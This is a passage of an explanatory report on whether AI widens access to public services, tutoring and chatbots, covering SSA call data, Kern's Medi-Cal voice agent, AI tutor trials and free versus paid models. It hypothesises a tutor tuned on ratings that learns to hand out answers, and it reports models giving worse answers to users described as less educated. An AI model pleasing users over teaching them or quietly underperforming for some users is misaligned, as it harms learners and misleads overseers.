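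The claim that the Social Security Administration served 65 per cent more callers than in the previous year is weak, because the yearly total includes months when the agency counted every automated response as a call. Until April 2025, someone who asked about a replacement card and then an office address counted twice. According to the agency's later figures, automation served 3.7 times as many callers on the national line between October 2024 and April 2025 as it had a year earlier, while employees served only 7 per cent more.

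The same figures also include evidence more favourable to the agency. From October 2025 to April 2026, the national line received almost exactly as many calls as in the same months two years earlier, but employees served 40 per cent more callers. At local offices, employees served 20 per cent fewer callers by phone, while the number served by automation rose from none to 5.7 million. Across both, employees answered about 34.7 million calls, up from 31.0 million. The SSA has therefore moved much of its human help by phone from local offices to the national line and put a bot in front of both, but it hasn't replaced human help overall.

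*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives the most recent average speed of answer as 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026. For July alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) put it at 0.6 minutes. If most callers now get through in under five minutes, few are being offered callbacks and the wait has almost vanished. But the average would also be very low if nearly everyone accepted a callback and waited an hour for it.

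The SSA no longer regularly publishes the callback times that would settle the dispute over waits, and the available figures come from two sides with a political interest in the answer. At a hearing in June 2026, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks still count as zero wait time and said they generally take less than 30 minutes (401(k) Specialist, *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*). Two months earlier, an investigation by Democratic senators had found waits more than ten times longer than the SSA claimed on its website (Sainato, 2026, *Democrats say cuts to social security have caused ‘customer service chaos’*).

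### AI calls that help people keep Medi-Cal

Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in Bakersfield, California, uses AI to phone members before they lose their benefits. Its members are on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. During the pandemic, most members' coverage renewed automatically. The rules allowing this ended in July 2025, and members who ignored the renewal forms mailed to them could lose their doctors and prescriptions.

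The plan had too few staff to call everyone, so it hired Careforce, a San Francisco company whose AI voice agent is called Angelica. The agent has access to each member's records. It starts calling three months before coverage expires, two months earlier than staff used to. It explains why the member has to renew, asks about changes such as a new job or a larger household, and directs them to the right web page. If it can't answer a question, it transfers the member to an employee or books an appointment.

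Vanessa Barahona, who cleans offices, had received her Medicaid renewal forms but hadn't thought about them until Angelica, an AI agent, called. It took her a minute to realise she wasn't talking to a human. Angelica spoke to her in Spanish, made an appointment for her to complete the paperwork, and moved it when it clashed with her job. She renewed in time, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. The agent speaks about 30 languages, and more than half of its calls to Kern members have been in Spanish.

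Kern Family has spent about $370,000 on the software, which had made more than 800,000 calls to the plan's 387,000 members by summer 2026. The plan estimates that it would have needed 40 more full-time workers, at a cost of $2.4 million, to make the same calls. The software costs about 46 cents a call, compared with $3 for staff. Kern Family says nobody lost a job and that staff now spend more time helping people with complicated forms. The plan had never been able to call everyone, so the software mostly expands access, although it also makes some calls that employees would once have made.

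The results are probably good but less dramatic than they sound. The California Health Care Foundation, which has invested $500,000 in Careforce, says Kern renewed 96 per cent of members in its first year with the software, compared with 38 per cent before. It also says that 70 per cent of members used to renew automatically, so the overall renewal rate under the old rules can't have been 38 per cent. That figure may cover only automatic renewals after the pandemic rules began to expire. The plan's chief executive told KFF Health News that these had fallen from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent.

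The 94.9 per cent renewal rate that Kern reported for April 2026 is more useful, but it isn't compared with the rate for similar members whom Angelica didn't call. Other things changed at about the same time. California began letting health plans contact members about renewals, the county told Kern when each member's coverage would expire, and county workers moved into the plan's main building to answer questions.

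Unlike the SSA, Kern has a strong financial reason to want the calls to work, because its funding depends on how many members it has. If Angelica wrongly told people that they had nothing to fill in, their coverage would lapse and Kern would lose money. Kern could then listen to the recordings to find out why.

The software also alerts staff when a member says they are unhappy with a call, so that someone can listen to it and follow up. A Kern manager told the foundation that this makes members less likely to file a grievance with the state. Members may get help sooner, but regulators may also hear about fewer problems. The state says it is tracking the use of AI closely but leaves each plan responsible for making sure its software follows the rules. County officials, not the plan or its AI, decide who is eligible.

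A plan's interests can still differ from its members'. Mark Duggan, an economist at Stanford who studies Medicaid, says people have long feared that insurers could use such software to choose their patients. A plan could, for instance, call healthy members repeatedly and make little effort to keep those who need expensive treatment, who would have no way of knowing that they were getting fewer reminders. No one has accused Kern of this. Duggan thinks Angelica could help people keep their coverage, but he says regulators need to police the technology.

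Critics also worry about privacy, biased software and lost jobs. Mistakes will do more harm from January 2027, when federal rules will require most Medicaid patients to renew twice a year and many to document 80 hours a month of work or community activity. Angelica will have to explain those rules to people who have never had to follow them, and someone who gets bad advice could lose their insurance within six months.

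## AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils

Kern Family Health Care's AI agent phones people whom its staff never had time to call. The British government similarly hopes to provide AI tutors for schoolchildren in England whose families can't pay for a human one. The Department for Education (2026) said in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* that schools would have AI tutors by the end of 2027.

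### England's plan

The 450,000 pupils receive free school meals, which go to children from low-income families. In 2024–25, 25.6 per cent of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5, a "strong pass", in both English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. The figure for other pupils was 52.8 per cent (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*).

The figure of 450,000 is the number of pupils who could get an AI tutor, not the number likely to use one. In January it covered Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16). In April, in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited companies to build tools for Years 9 and 10 only, but kept the same figure. If the three year groups are about the same size, about 300,000 of these pupils are in Years 9 and 10.

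The case for the plan is that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning "by around five months". That figure comes from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which reviews evidence on teaching methods, and is based on studies of human tutors. Chantler-Hicks reports that the studies covered tuition by "a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult", and that short sessions three to five times a week worked best. The Department for Education said it wanted to bring AI tools "to a similar level of quality", but did not claim they had reached it. Becky Francis, who runs the EEF, says the evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy".

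The department says children from wealthier families are now far more likely to have a tutor. Private tutoring can cost hundreds or even thousands of pounds a year, according to DSIT. England used to have a national tutoring programme, but ministers seem unwilling to revive it. Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads a head teachers' union, said he was disappointed by this and that closing the gap "cannot be done on the cheap" (GB News, *AI teachers set to be rolled out in British classrooms*).

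Whether the plan counts as expanding access therefore depends on what the government would otherwise have done. A pupil who has no tutor today would gain an AI one, but if the government would otherwise have revived a tutoring programme, that pupil would get software in place of a person.

The work is at an early stage. In June 2026, eight suppliers won equal shares of a £2.88 million contract, according to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. They included Google, the exam company Pearson and Eedi, a British maths company. Google dropped out within weeks and was replaced by the consultancy PA Consulting, according to *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026). The money pays for research and prototypes. DSIT's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, says the finished tools will have to be bought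 separately. It also says that the AI tutors already on sale are "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base".

Teacher-supervised testing in schools was due to start in summer 2026. In July the programme's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, still listed the work as in the "Discovery" phase. The government does not appear to have published any results yet.

### Complementing teachers or replacing them

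Ministers promise that the AI will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. Susan Acland-Hood, the Department for Education's most senior official, told MPs that she did not expect pupils to sit "in rows in the classroom interacting with their screen". Kenney reported that she described the tools as help with things like homework.

That protects lessons, but a pupil doing homework in the evening has no teacher nearby. Carl Morris of the Tutors' Association complains that the plan gives "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses the AI. His members have an obvious interest in saying so, but he has identified a problem with the tests. If teachers supervise the tests and pupils later use the tools alone, good results may not carry over.

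The planned trials will measure how much pupils learn, including disadvantaged pupils, but this can't show whether the AI replaced anyone. A school could keep all its teachers and still cancel a teaching assistant's maths group because the software covers the same topics. To test the promise, the department would have to count the hours of tutoring and small-group teaching that pupils on free school meals get from adults, before and after their school adopts the AI. It would then have to compare the change with that in similar schools without the AI.

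Tes reports that companies selling tutoring to schools, such as Third Space Learning, increasingly use AI and market it as an assistant for busy teachers. Some teachers told their union, the NEU, that they don't want AI tutors in classrooms, even for children who have fallen behind. The Tutor Trust, which provides human tutors, argues that AI should not replace them, partly because good tutors act as role models.

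The government also wants to narrow the gap between poorer pupils and the rest, which is harder than just helping poorer pupils. It intends the tools for all pupils, including the most able. If all pupils gain equally, the gap will stay the same, and if keen pupils use the AI more, it could widen.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in state schools. It tested Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy added to its practice exercises and videos. Khanmigo offers hints and asks questions, such as how the pupil got an answer of 48, instead of giving the solution.

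The experiment ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were roughly 11 to 14 and behind in maths, and about two thirds qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. They were already scheduled for daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in these sessions. The other year groups carried on as before, and in 14 of the schools they used other practice software at least part of the time.

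Pupils in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare gains on different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, which would move the same pupil to about the 62nd.

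These figures include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. That estimate would be too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to those still attending.

Even the small average gain is uncertain. In the first year it was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Khan Academy also used pupils' scores on the same test to choose their exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's own exams, which were not used to choose exercises.

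The AI may have contributed little to the gain. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI found an average of about 0.005 an hour, and about 0.009 in the classes that used their practice time best. Within the Khanmigo group, pupils who mastered more skills made more progress, but pupils who chatted more did not, once the researchers allowed for the skills they had mastered. (Pupils chose how much to chat, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

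The simplest explanation is that pupils rarely asked for help. The researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96 per cent tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

When pupils did write to Khanmigo, only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to its questions, 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 per cent were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9 per cent were about something else, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a number is the appropriate reply to a question such as "what is 6 times 8?"

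In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically soon after the page loaded, but pupils wrote to it no more than before. Its leaders have admitted that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, and have since redesigned it to take part throughout practice.

More use of AI tutors might not produce much more learning either. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

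Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 a pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year. At $15 for a gain of 0.06 standard deviations, the software costs $250 per standard deviation, while tutoring that costs $3,000 for a gain of 0.3 costs $10,000. The software is therefore excellent value for a district with little to spend, but it isn't a substitute for a tutor, because buying a pupil five licences won't multiply the gain by five. The $15 also excludes the pay of the adults who ran the sessions, whom the district already employed.

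### Reading software that children seldom opened

The pupils in Tennessee did the exercises for about half an hour a week on average. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) found that even this is hard to achieve. They ran two trials of an AI reading tutor in American school districts, and over 80 per cent of the pupils were disadvantaged. One trial involved 174 children aged roughly 6 to 11 in after-school programmes, and the other involved 181 children aged roughly 6 to 9 during the school day.

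Every child had access to the AI, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them a human helper as well. The helpers chatted with the children, encouraged them and dealt with technical problems, but did not teach reading. They were staff in the after-school programmes and, in the other district, middle school pupils who did well in English and had a free period.

The children were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among those without a helper, 39 per cent in the after-school programmes and 47 per cent in the other district never used the software. Average use was about 2 minutes a week in the first group and 5 in the second. The company that provides the software says children usually need 30 minutes a week to benefit.

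Helpers raised use by about 1 minute a week after school and 4 minutes during the school day, although they spent up to half of each session talking with the children. Over the whole trial, this added about 22 minutes per child in one district and 98 in the other. Neither group's reading scores improved. Because the comparison group also had the AI, the trials can't show whether it would teach children to read if they used it properly.

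The trials lasted between 14 and 31 weeks, but on average a child used the software in only four or five of those weeks. This may not be mostly the children's fault. Having a helper did not make a child more likely to try the software even once, and results varied widely between sites. Some sites may not have run the sessions for every child. A school without enough staff to give children individual help may also not have enough to make sure they log in.

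Children who used the AI were more likely to be high achievers already and less likely to receive special education. Oreopoulos and Low cite similar evidence from other technology, including a finding that advantaged families are more likely to take up optional educational resources. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on homework, because pupils will usually choose whether to use the AI.

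### Trials with larger gains

AI tutors have produced better results when pupils talked to them as part of the lesson. Oreopoulos and Low summarise a trial of Rori, a maths tutor used through WhatsApp, in 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils who had two sessions a week in school improved their scores by about 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without Rori. Good human tutoring has had about the same effect elsewhere.

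The results may differ from Tennessee's partly because of what pupils would otherwise have had. Older learning software also worked best where it replaced especially weak teaching. This supports the hope that AI will help most where people have had the least help. However, the Tennessee pupils already had a small-group session with an adult and often other software, so the two trials don't compare the same thing.

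Advantaged students can also gain a lot. Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor that staff had built for the course. They learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, according to tests taken immediately afterwards. However, Harvard students are used to studying alone, and two lessons give little evidence of whether anyone would keep using the tutor for a year.

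An AI tutor can also do harm. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that guided students without doing the work for them avoided the harm. Khan Academy had already designed Khanmigo to withhold answers over similar worries. This design makes the low use in Tennessee harder to fix, because some of the pupils who wrote to Khanmigo only wanted the answer.

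### A human tutor who checks the AI's messages

Eedi, one of the suppliers in England's programme, uses an AI that starts a conversation when a pupil gets a diagnostic question wrong, so the pupil doesn't have to ask for help. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misunderstanding, so the pupil's choice is a good guide to what the AI should explain. The lesson continues once the pupil has dealt with that difficulty.

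Eedi and Google DeepMind tested AI tutoring in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. For each tutoring session, pupils were randomly assigned to chat with a human tutor, chat with the AI or get hints written in advance. A human tutor read every message from the AI and could change it before the pupil saw it. When pupils moved on to a harder topic, they succeeded 66 per cent of the time after the AI sessions, 61 per cent after human tutoring and 56 per cent after the hints, according to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*.

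The trial doesn't support the Stanford SCALE Initiative's suggestion that AI can be "a reliable instructional tool on its own", because tutors reviewed the AI's messages before pupils saw them. According to Eedi's *Launched*, tutors sent 74.4 per cent of the messages unchanged and changed or rejected the rest. The initiative puts the share sent with little or no editing only slightly higher, at 76.4 per cent, so few of the changes seem to have been minor. The trial didn't test how pupils would have done if tutors had sent every message unchanged.

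Eedi also presented the tutor to pupils as human. Borrowers in China were less likely to keep promises they had made to a machine, and some pupils might similarly make less effort if they knew their tutor was software. If so, results would be worse in a school that told pupils it was using AI, as any school should.

The lead over human tutors is also uncertain. Eedi's analysis gave a 93.6 per cent probability that the supervised AI was better, and the company says it holds the findings "lightly". The result measures success on the next topic, which can't be converted into a year's progress, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.06 from Tennessee.

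A second trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, should be more informative. It lasts 12 weeks and uses a standard maths test. One group gets practice questions and videos, another gets a human tutor, and two get the AI, which has more information about the pupil in one group than in the other. Eedi expected results in summer 2026. But a human tutor again checks every AI message, so this trial won't show how the AI performs unsupervised either.

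### AI that helps the tutor

In a third design, a person does the teaching. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers developed, reads the chat between a pupil and a human tutor and suggests replies that only the tutor can see. The tutor can use a suggestion, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of AI assistance for 783 tutors and 1,013 children in nine American schools with federal funding for low-income pupils. The trial ran from March to May 2024, so the language model is now very old. The researchers gave the AI to about half the tutors at random. Pupils whose tutors had the AI passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for pupils of the other tutors.

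The least skilled tutors gained most from the AI, as the least skilled customer service agents did from the AI that suggested replies. Among pupils of low-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65 per cent with the AI and 56 per cent without it. Tutors with the AI were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to offer vague encouragement. Pupils took the tests minutes after the teaching, and the trial was not designed to measure effects on end-of-year exams.

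The AI cost about $20 per tutor a year. FEV Tutor, the company that employed the tutors, started using it in all its sessions but had stopped operating by January 2025. Cheap AI can make a weak tutor nearly as good as a strong one, but it doesn't remove the cost of paying the tutor.

### Which design poor schools are getting

Most of the disadvantaged pupils in these trials used AI with an adult in the room. In Tennessee, a teacher supervised the session and could follow pupils' progress on a dashboard, but did not check what Khanmigo wrote before the pupil read it. The helpers in the reading trials did not check the AI's output beforehand either. This arrangement is cheap because schools already employ the adults, but the supervision is much weaker than Eedi's.

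England has not settled on a design for AI tutoring. Official descriptions mention supervised testing, homework and detailed feedback to teachers, which could lead to very different services. Pupils who use the AI at home would work without any adult, and that arrangement has the least evidence. None of the trials discussed here tested an AI tutor for homework among disadvantaged pupils over a school year.

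Having a person check every message would be expensive, but perhaps less than it sounds. Suppose all 450,000 pupils had one half-hour chat a week and a tutor could supervise five chats at once (both figures are invented). That would take 45,000 hours a week, or 1,500 tutors working 30 hours each. One-to-one tutoring for the same time would take 7,500 tutors. The government would again be paying for a national tutoring service, though a much smaller one.

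Families who can pay may get the best combination, a human tutor who uses AI to prepare and explain, while pupils on free school meals may get only the AI. John Nichols, the Tutors' Association's president, told Kenney that many tutors already use AI. This would be a service tier set by price, though the poorer pupils would still be better off than with no tutor, provided the AI teaches well.

### How a school would notice bad teaching

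Parents who pay for a tutor can sit in on a lesson, ask what their child learned and hire someone else. A pupil whose school has bought an AI tutor can't choose another, but can stop using it. Khan Academy could see that pupils were ignoring Khanmigo but couldn't tell why from the records alone, as with customers who leave without complaining.

Pupils who keep using a bad tutor may not realise it is bad. Someone learning fractions for the first time can't judge whether an explanation is misleading. Teachers could tell, but Nichols points out that one teacher can't read every conversation closely. He also worries about a child confiding something serious to the AI, such as abuse at home, which an adult would need to see quickly.

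Dashboards usually show time spent and exercises completed, so they can hide the problem. A tutor that gives away answers could increase the number of exercises completed while pupils learned less, as happened with unrestricted GPT-4. If a company adjusted its AI to raise completion rates or pupils' ratings, the AI might learn to give bigger and bigger hints. This would be an alignment failure, because the AI would be pleasing pupils instead of teaching them. The school would see encouraging numbers until the exams. None of the trials here reports this happening.

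A school would also struggle to detect harm from its own test results. Suppose it gave the AI to 100 pupils chosen at random and compared them with 100 others. By chance alone, the two groups' average scores would typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations (√(1/100 + 1/100)). The school could be fairly confident that a difference was real only if it were at least twice as large, about 0.28, which is nearly the whole average benefit of human tutoring. Allowing for pupils' earlier scores might halve this threshold, but a tutor that set pupils back by 0.1 would still probably go undetected. The Tennessee study took 18 schools and two years to find a gain of 0.06, and that result is still borderline.

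Schools therefore depend on somebody else to test the tools, and companies' own claims are a poor guide. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported that a government-backed pilot found most firms' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate". The EDDS Institute told Parliament that the school systems it audited relied on documents and policies for compliance, while the controls meant to put these into practice were incomplete or lacked evidence. In separate evidence, Tollon and Wieczorek argued that AI tutors face a lower standard of proof than other changes to teaching or staffing, which usually require careful pilots first.

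The government is developing benchmarks that test an AI's replies in realistic classroom exchanges, including ones that raise concerns about a child's safety. These could catch tutors that explain things wrongly or give away answers too readily, and officials could rerun them whenever a company changes its model. They can't show whether real pupils will use the tool or learn from it. According to the programme's page, the benchmarks are not currently meant to show schools which tools are suitable.

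Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education will also run a certification scheme for educational technology, and may make it compulsory if too few companies take part. A certificate will be most useful to poorer schools if it requires evidence that pupils learned something, since those schools are least able to check products themselves.

The suppliers in the AI tutoring programme will report on their own impact at the end of the pilot, which gives them an incentive to present it favourably. The department also promises trials through its EdTech Testbed, which will test products in more than 1,000 schools and colleges. The Education Endowment Foundation will help to run the testbed, according to its *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*.

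In November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) also invited schools to join three randomized trials of how AI affects learning, with particular attention to disadvantaged pupils (*EEF launches three landmark studies*). One trial, in up to 51 schools, will test Google Gemini's guided mode for maths homework over six weeks. Another, in up to 63 schools, will compare guided AI, ordinary AI and no AI for science revision, then test pupils without help one or two weeks later. The third, in up to 20 schools, will examine how much pupils remember of their biology lessons after about three weeks and whether they can judge when to leave a task to AI.

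These trials are good tests of the risk that pupils let the AI do their thinking. The homework trial in particular fills a gap in the evidence, because Acland-Hood has homework in mind for the new tools. But the trials will use general products from Google and Microsoft, and will last only weeks. They will take place in spring and summer 2027, just months before the new tutors are due in schools.

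Acland-Hood says that if the tools don't work, "we will not do it". The department would be more likely to find out whether they work if it introduced them in stages and chose by lottery which schools go first. Pupils in Year 10 when the tools arrive would take their GCSEs in summer 2029. If the second group of schools waited until then to start, the department could compare the two groups' results to see how much the AI had helped pupils on free school meals, and whether it had helped their better-off classmates more.

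## Free and paid models, and answers that vary with the user

A school chooses one AI tutor for all its pupils, but at home one pupil may use a free chatbot while a classmate's parents pay for a more capable one. Even if both pupils use the same chatbot, it may answer them differently because of how they write or what they have told it about themselves.

### Who uses which chatbot

Richer Americans use most chatbots more than poorer Americans do, but the gap varies widely from one chatbot to another. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 US adults in March and April 2026 and asked which AI services they had used in the past week.

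Percentage of each service's weekly users, by household income:

| | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 | 80 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15 | 64 |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 60 |
| Google Gemini | 20 | 56 |
| Grok | 22 | 56 |
| Meta AI | 32 | 37 |
| All US adults | 24 | 50 |

Dividing each share by that group's share of the population shows how likely each group is to use a service. By this calculation, adults in the top group were about 1.7 times as likely as those in the bottom group to use ChatGPT in a given week, and six times as likely to use Claude. The Claude figure is rough, because only about 13 of the 201 surveyed Claude users had household incomes under $50,000. Lower-income adults were nearly twice as likely as richer ones to use Meta AI, perhaps because Meta builds it into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people come across it without looking for a chatbot.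 Retired people tend to have lower incomes and use AI less, so age probably explains part of these gaps.

The gap between countries is much larger. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank article by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Even a free chatbot requires internet access, and in poor countries a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget, while food already takes about 60 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills in 2023.

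In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) examined what people in different countries use Claude for. They matched Anthropic's samples of a million conversations to occupations and calculated an index of how concentrated AI use is in well-paid work. The index is zero when use leans towards neither well-paid nor badly paid work, and approaches 1 as use becomes concentrated in the best-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 per cent of workers have professional jobs.

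The index classifies the task, not the person doing it. If a cleaner asks Claude to help with her son's coursework, the conversation counts as a teacher's. The evidence that AI use is spreading to lower-paid work is also mixed. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, about as many as chance would produce, and in only 32 of 108 in the three months before that. Worldwide, the average wage of the occupations matched to conversations fell by 5.5 per cent over 13 months, which is a better sign.

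People who start using AI early may also get more out of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* reports Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate than newer users. Anthropic found that differences in task, country or model did not explain this, but its researchers acknowledge that early users may have been more skilled from the start.

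### What people get for paying

ChatGPT's free plan has improved, but OpenAI now reserves its stronger models for subscribers. In August 2026, it gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. According to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), subscribers to Plus ($20 a month) and more expensive plans got an updated version of Sol, the flagship model, which had been closed to free users since its release. Luna and the updated Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had answered everyday questions on both free and paid plans.

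Both new models, Luna and Sol, scored higher than the older GPT-5.5 Instant on two health tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 out of 100, Luna 53.3 and Sol 55.0. On a version based on clinicians' work, the scores were 38.4, 44.1 and 54.0. Someone with an ordinary health question therefore loses little by not paying, while a clinician would lose more.

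The difference in factual errors between Luna and Sol also depends on the question. On medical, legal and financial questions, answers containing an error were 62 per cent less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant and 68 per cent less common with Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Luna would therefore give 38 faulty answers for every 32 from Sol. On two other sets of questions, errors fell by roughly 30 per cent with Luna and 60 per cent with Sol, so Luna made about 75 per cent more errors than Sol (70 ÷ 40). OpenAI chose questions that models often get wrong, so these tests don't show how often errors occur in everyday use.

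But Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried Sol with real users.

Free users have also lost automatic access to a stronger reasoning model. ChatGPT used to pass some of their harder questions to one, but in December 2025 OpenAI stopped this on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, so users had to select the stronger model themselves, Gizbot reported. Since August, the "Think" button on these plans has only given Luna more time to work on an answer, and people who don't know when a question needs more thought may never press it. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised OpenAI for giving free users no access to its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than free users' previous default model, which is also true.

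GPT-6 followed in October. In its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI promised GPT-6 Sol to subscribers and GPT-6 Luna to free users, but at the end of the month its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed the older Luna for free users. Subscribers began getting GPT-6.2 on 23 November. Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that free and Go users will not get the model for now and that OpenAI has given no date.

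In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 made far fewer errors than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported a mistake. The two models did about equally well on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones, so subscribers with a legal or medical problem probably gained little from the upgrade. One possible explanation for this pattern is that OpenAI worked hardest on the mistakes that users report.

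ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month but uses the same model as the free plan and shows advertisements. Free users also get a smaller memory and can discuss less text at once, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Their text chats are unlimited, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits on uploading files and images. Someone who wants help with many letters from a benefits office may have to type some of them out or wait to upload them.

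Anthropic also reserves its flagship model for people who pay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on paid plans, but Anthropic says subscribers to Pro, one of the cheaper plans, have to buy extra credits to use it. But in July 2026, ElevAI's guide *Working with Claude* reported that free users had Sonnet 5, which scored just below the more expensive Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks.

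These differences don't look like Dupuit's missing roof, because stronger models cost more to run. OpenAI describes Luna as the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, so saving money would be reason enough to give it to people who don't pay. Advertising may pay for some of their access, as in the economic model where it funds a usable service for people who wouldn't buy one. OpenAI said when it announced the ads that they would support its commitment to making AI accessible to everyone.

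Epoch AI's figures on who uses each chatbot don't include who pays for it, so they can't show how closely access to the better models is related to income. A Plus subscription costs $240 a year, which is 1.2 per cent of a household income of $20,000 and 0.24 per cent of one of $100,000.

### When the same ability gets cheaper

Abilities can move quickly from paid plans to free ones. Luna is smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant but did better on all four of OpenAI's health tests. So in August, free users began getting better answers to health questions than subscribers got from the default model in July.

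Falling costs don't necessarily close the gap, because subscribers' models improve as well. Suppose a company spends *r* times as much on each answer for a subscriber as on each answer for a free user, and the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year. Free users will reach the quality that subscribers have today after

*t* = ln *r* ÷ ln *k* years.

If *r* and *k* are both 10 (invented figures), free users are always a year behind. If costs fall a hundredfold each year instead, free users are six months behind. But models also improve faster in that case, so the difference in quality at any moment may be as large as before.

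Whether that difference matters depends on the task. A widow who asks which form transfers her husband's car needs one correct answer, and once the free model reliably gives it, a better model won't help her more. But a tenant disputing an eviction has an opponent, and if the landlord's lawyer uses a stronger AI, the tenant's chances may not improve even if the free chatbot gets better every year.

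Free and paid users can also differ in how much work AI does for them, as well as in the quality of the answers they get. OpenAI's Pro plans, at $100 to $500 a month, now offer "dots", agents with their own cloud computers that keep working on a goal between conversations. OpenAI is introducing them gradually, and at launch left out Pro subscribers in the UK and the European Economic Area. A free user can ask how to challenge an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, while a Pro subscriber could have an agent collect the relevant emails, draft the appeal and keep track of the deadline.

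### The man from the Russian village

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether the same model would give some users worse answers. They put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. One user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another, Jimmy, came from a small town in Texas and had little schooling. A third, Alexei, came from a Russian village and wrote broken English.

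The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3, all now very old, on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse when given a biography of a less educated user than when given no biography.

Jimmy's biography differs from the neuroscientist's in much more than education, so the researchers also tested pairs of biographies that had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education.

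Percentage of science questions answered correctly in the fairer test:

| User described in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
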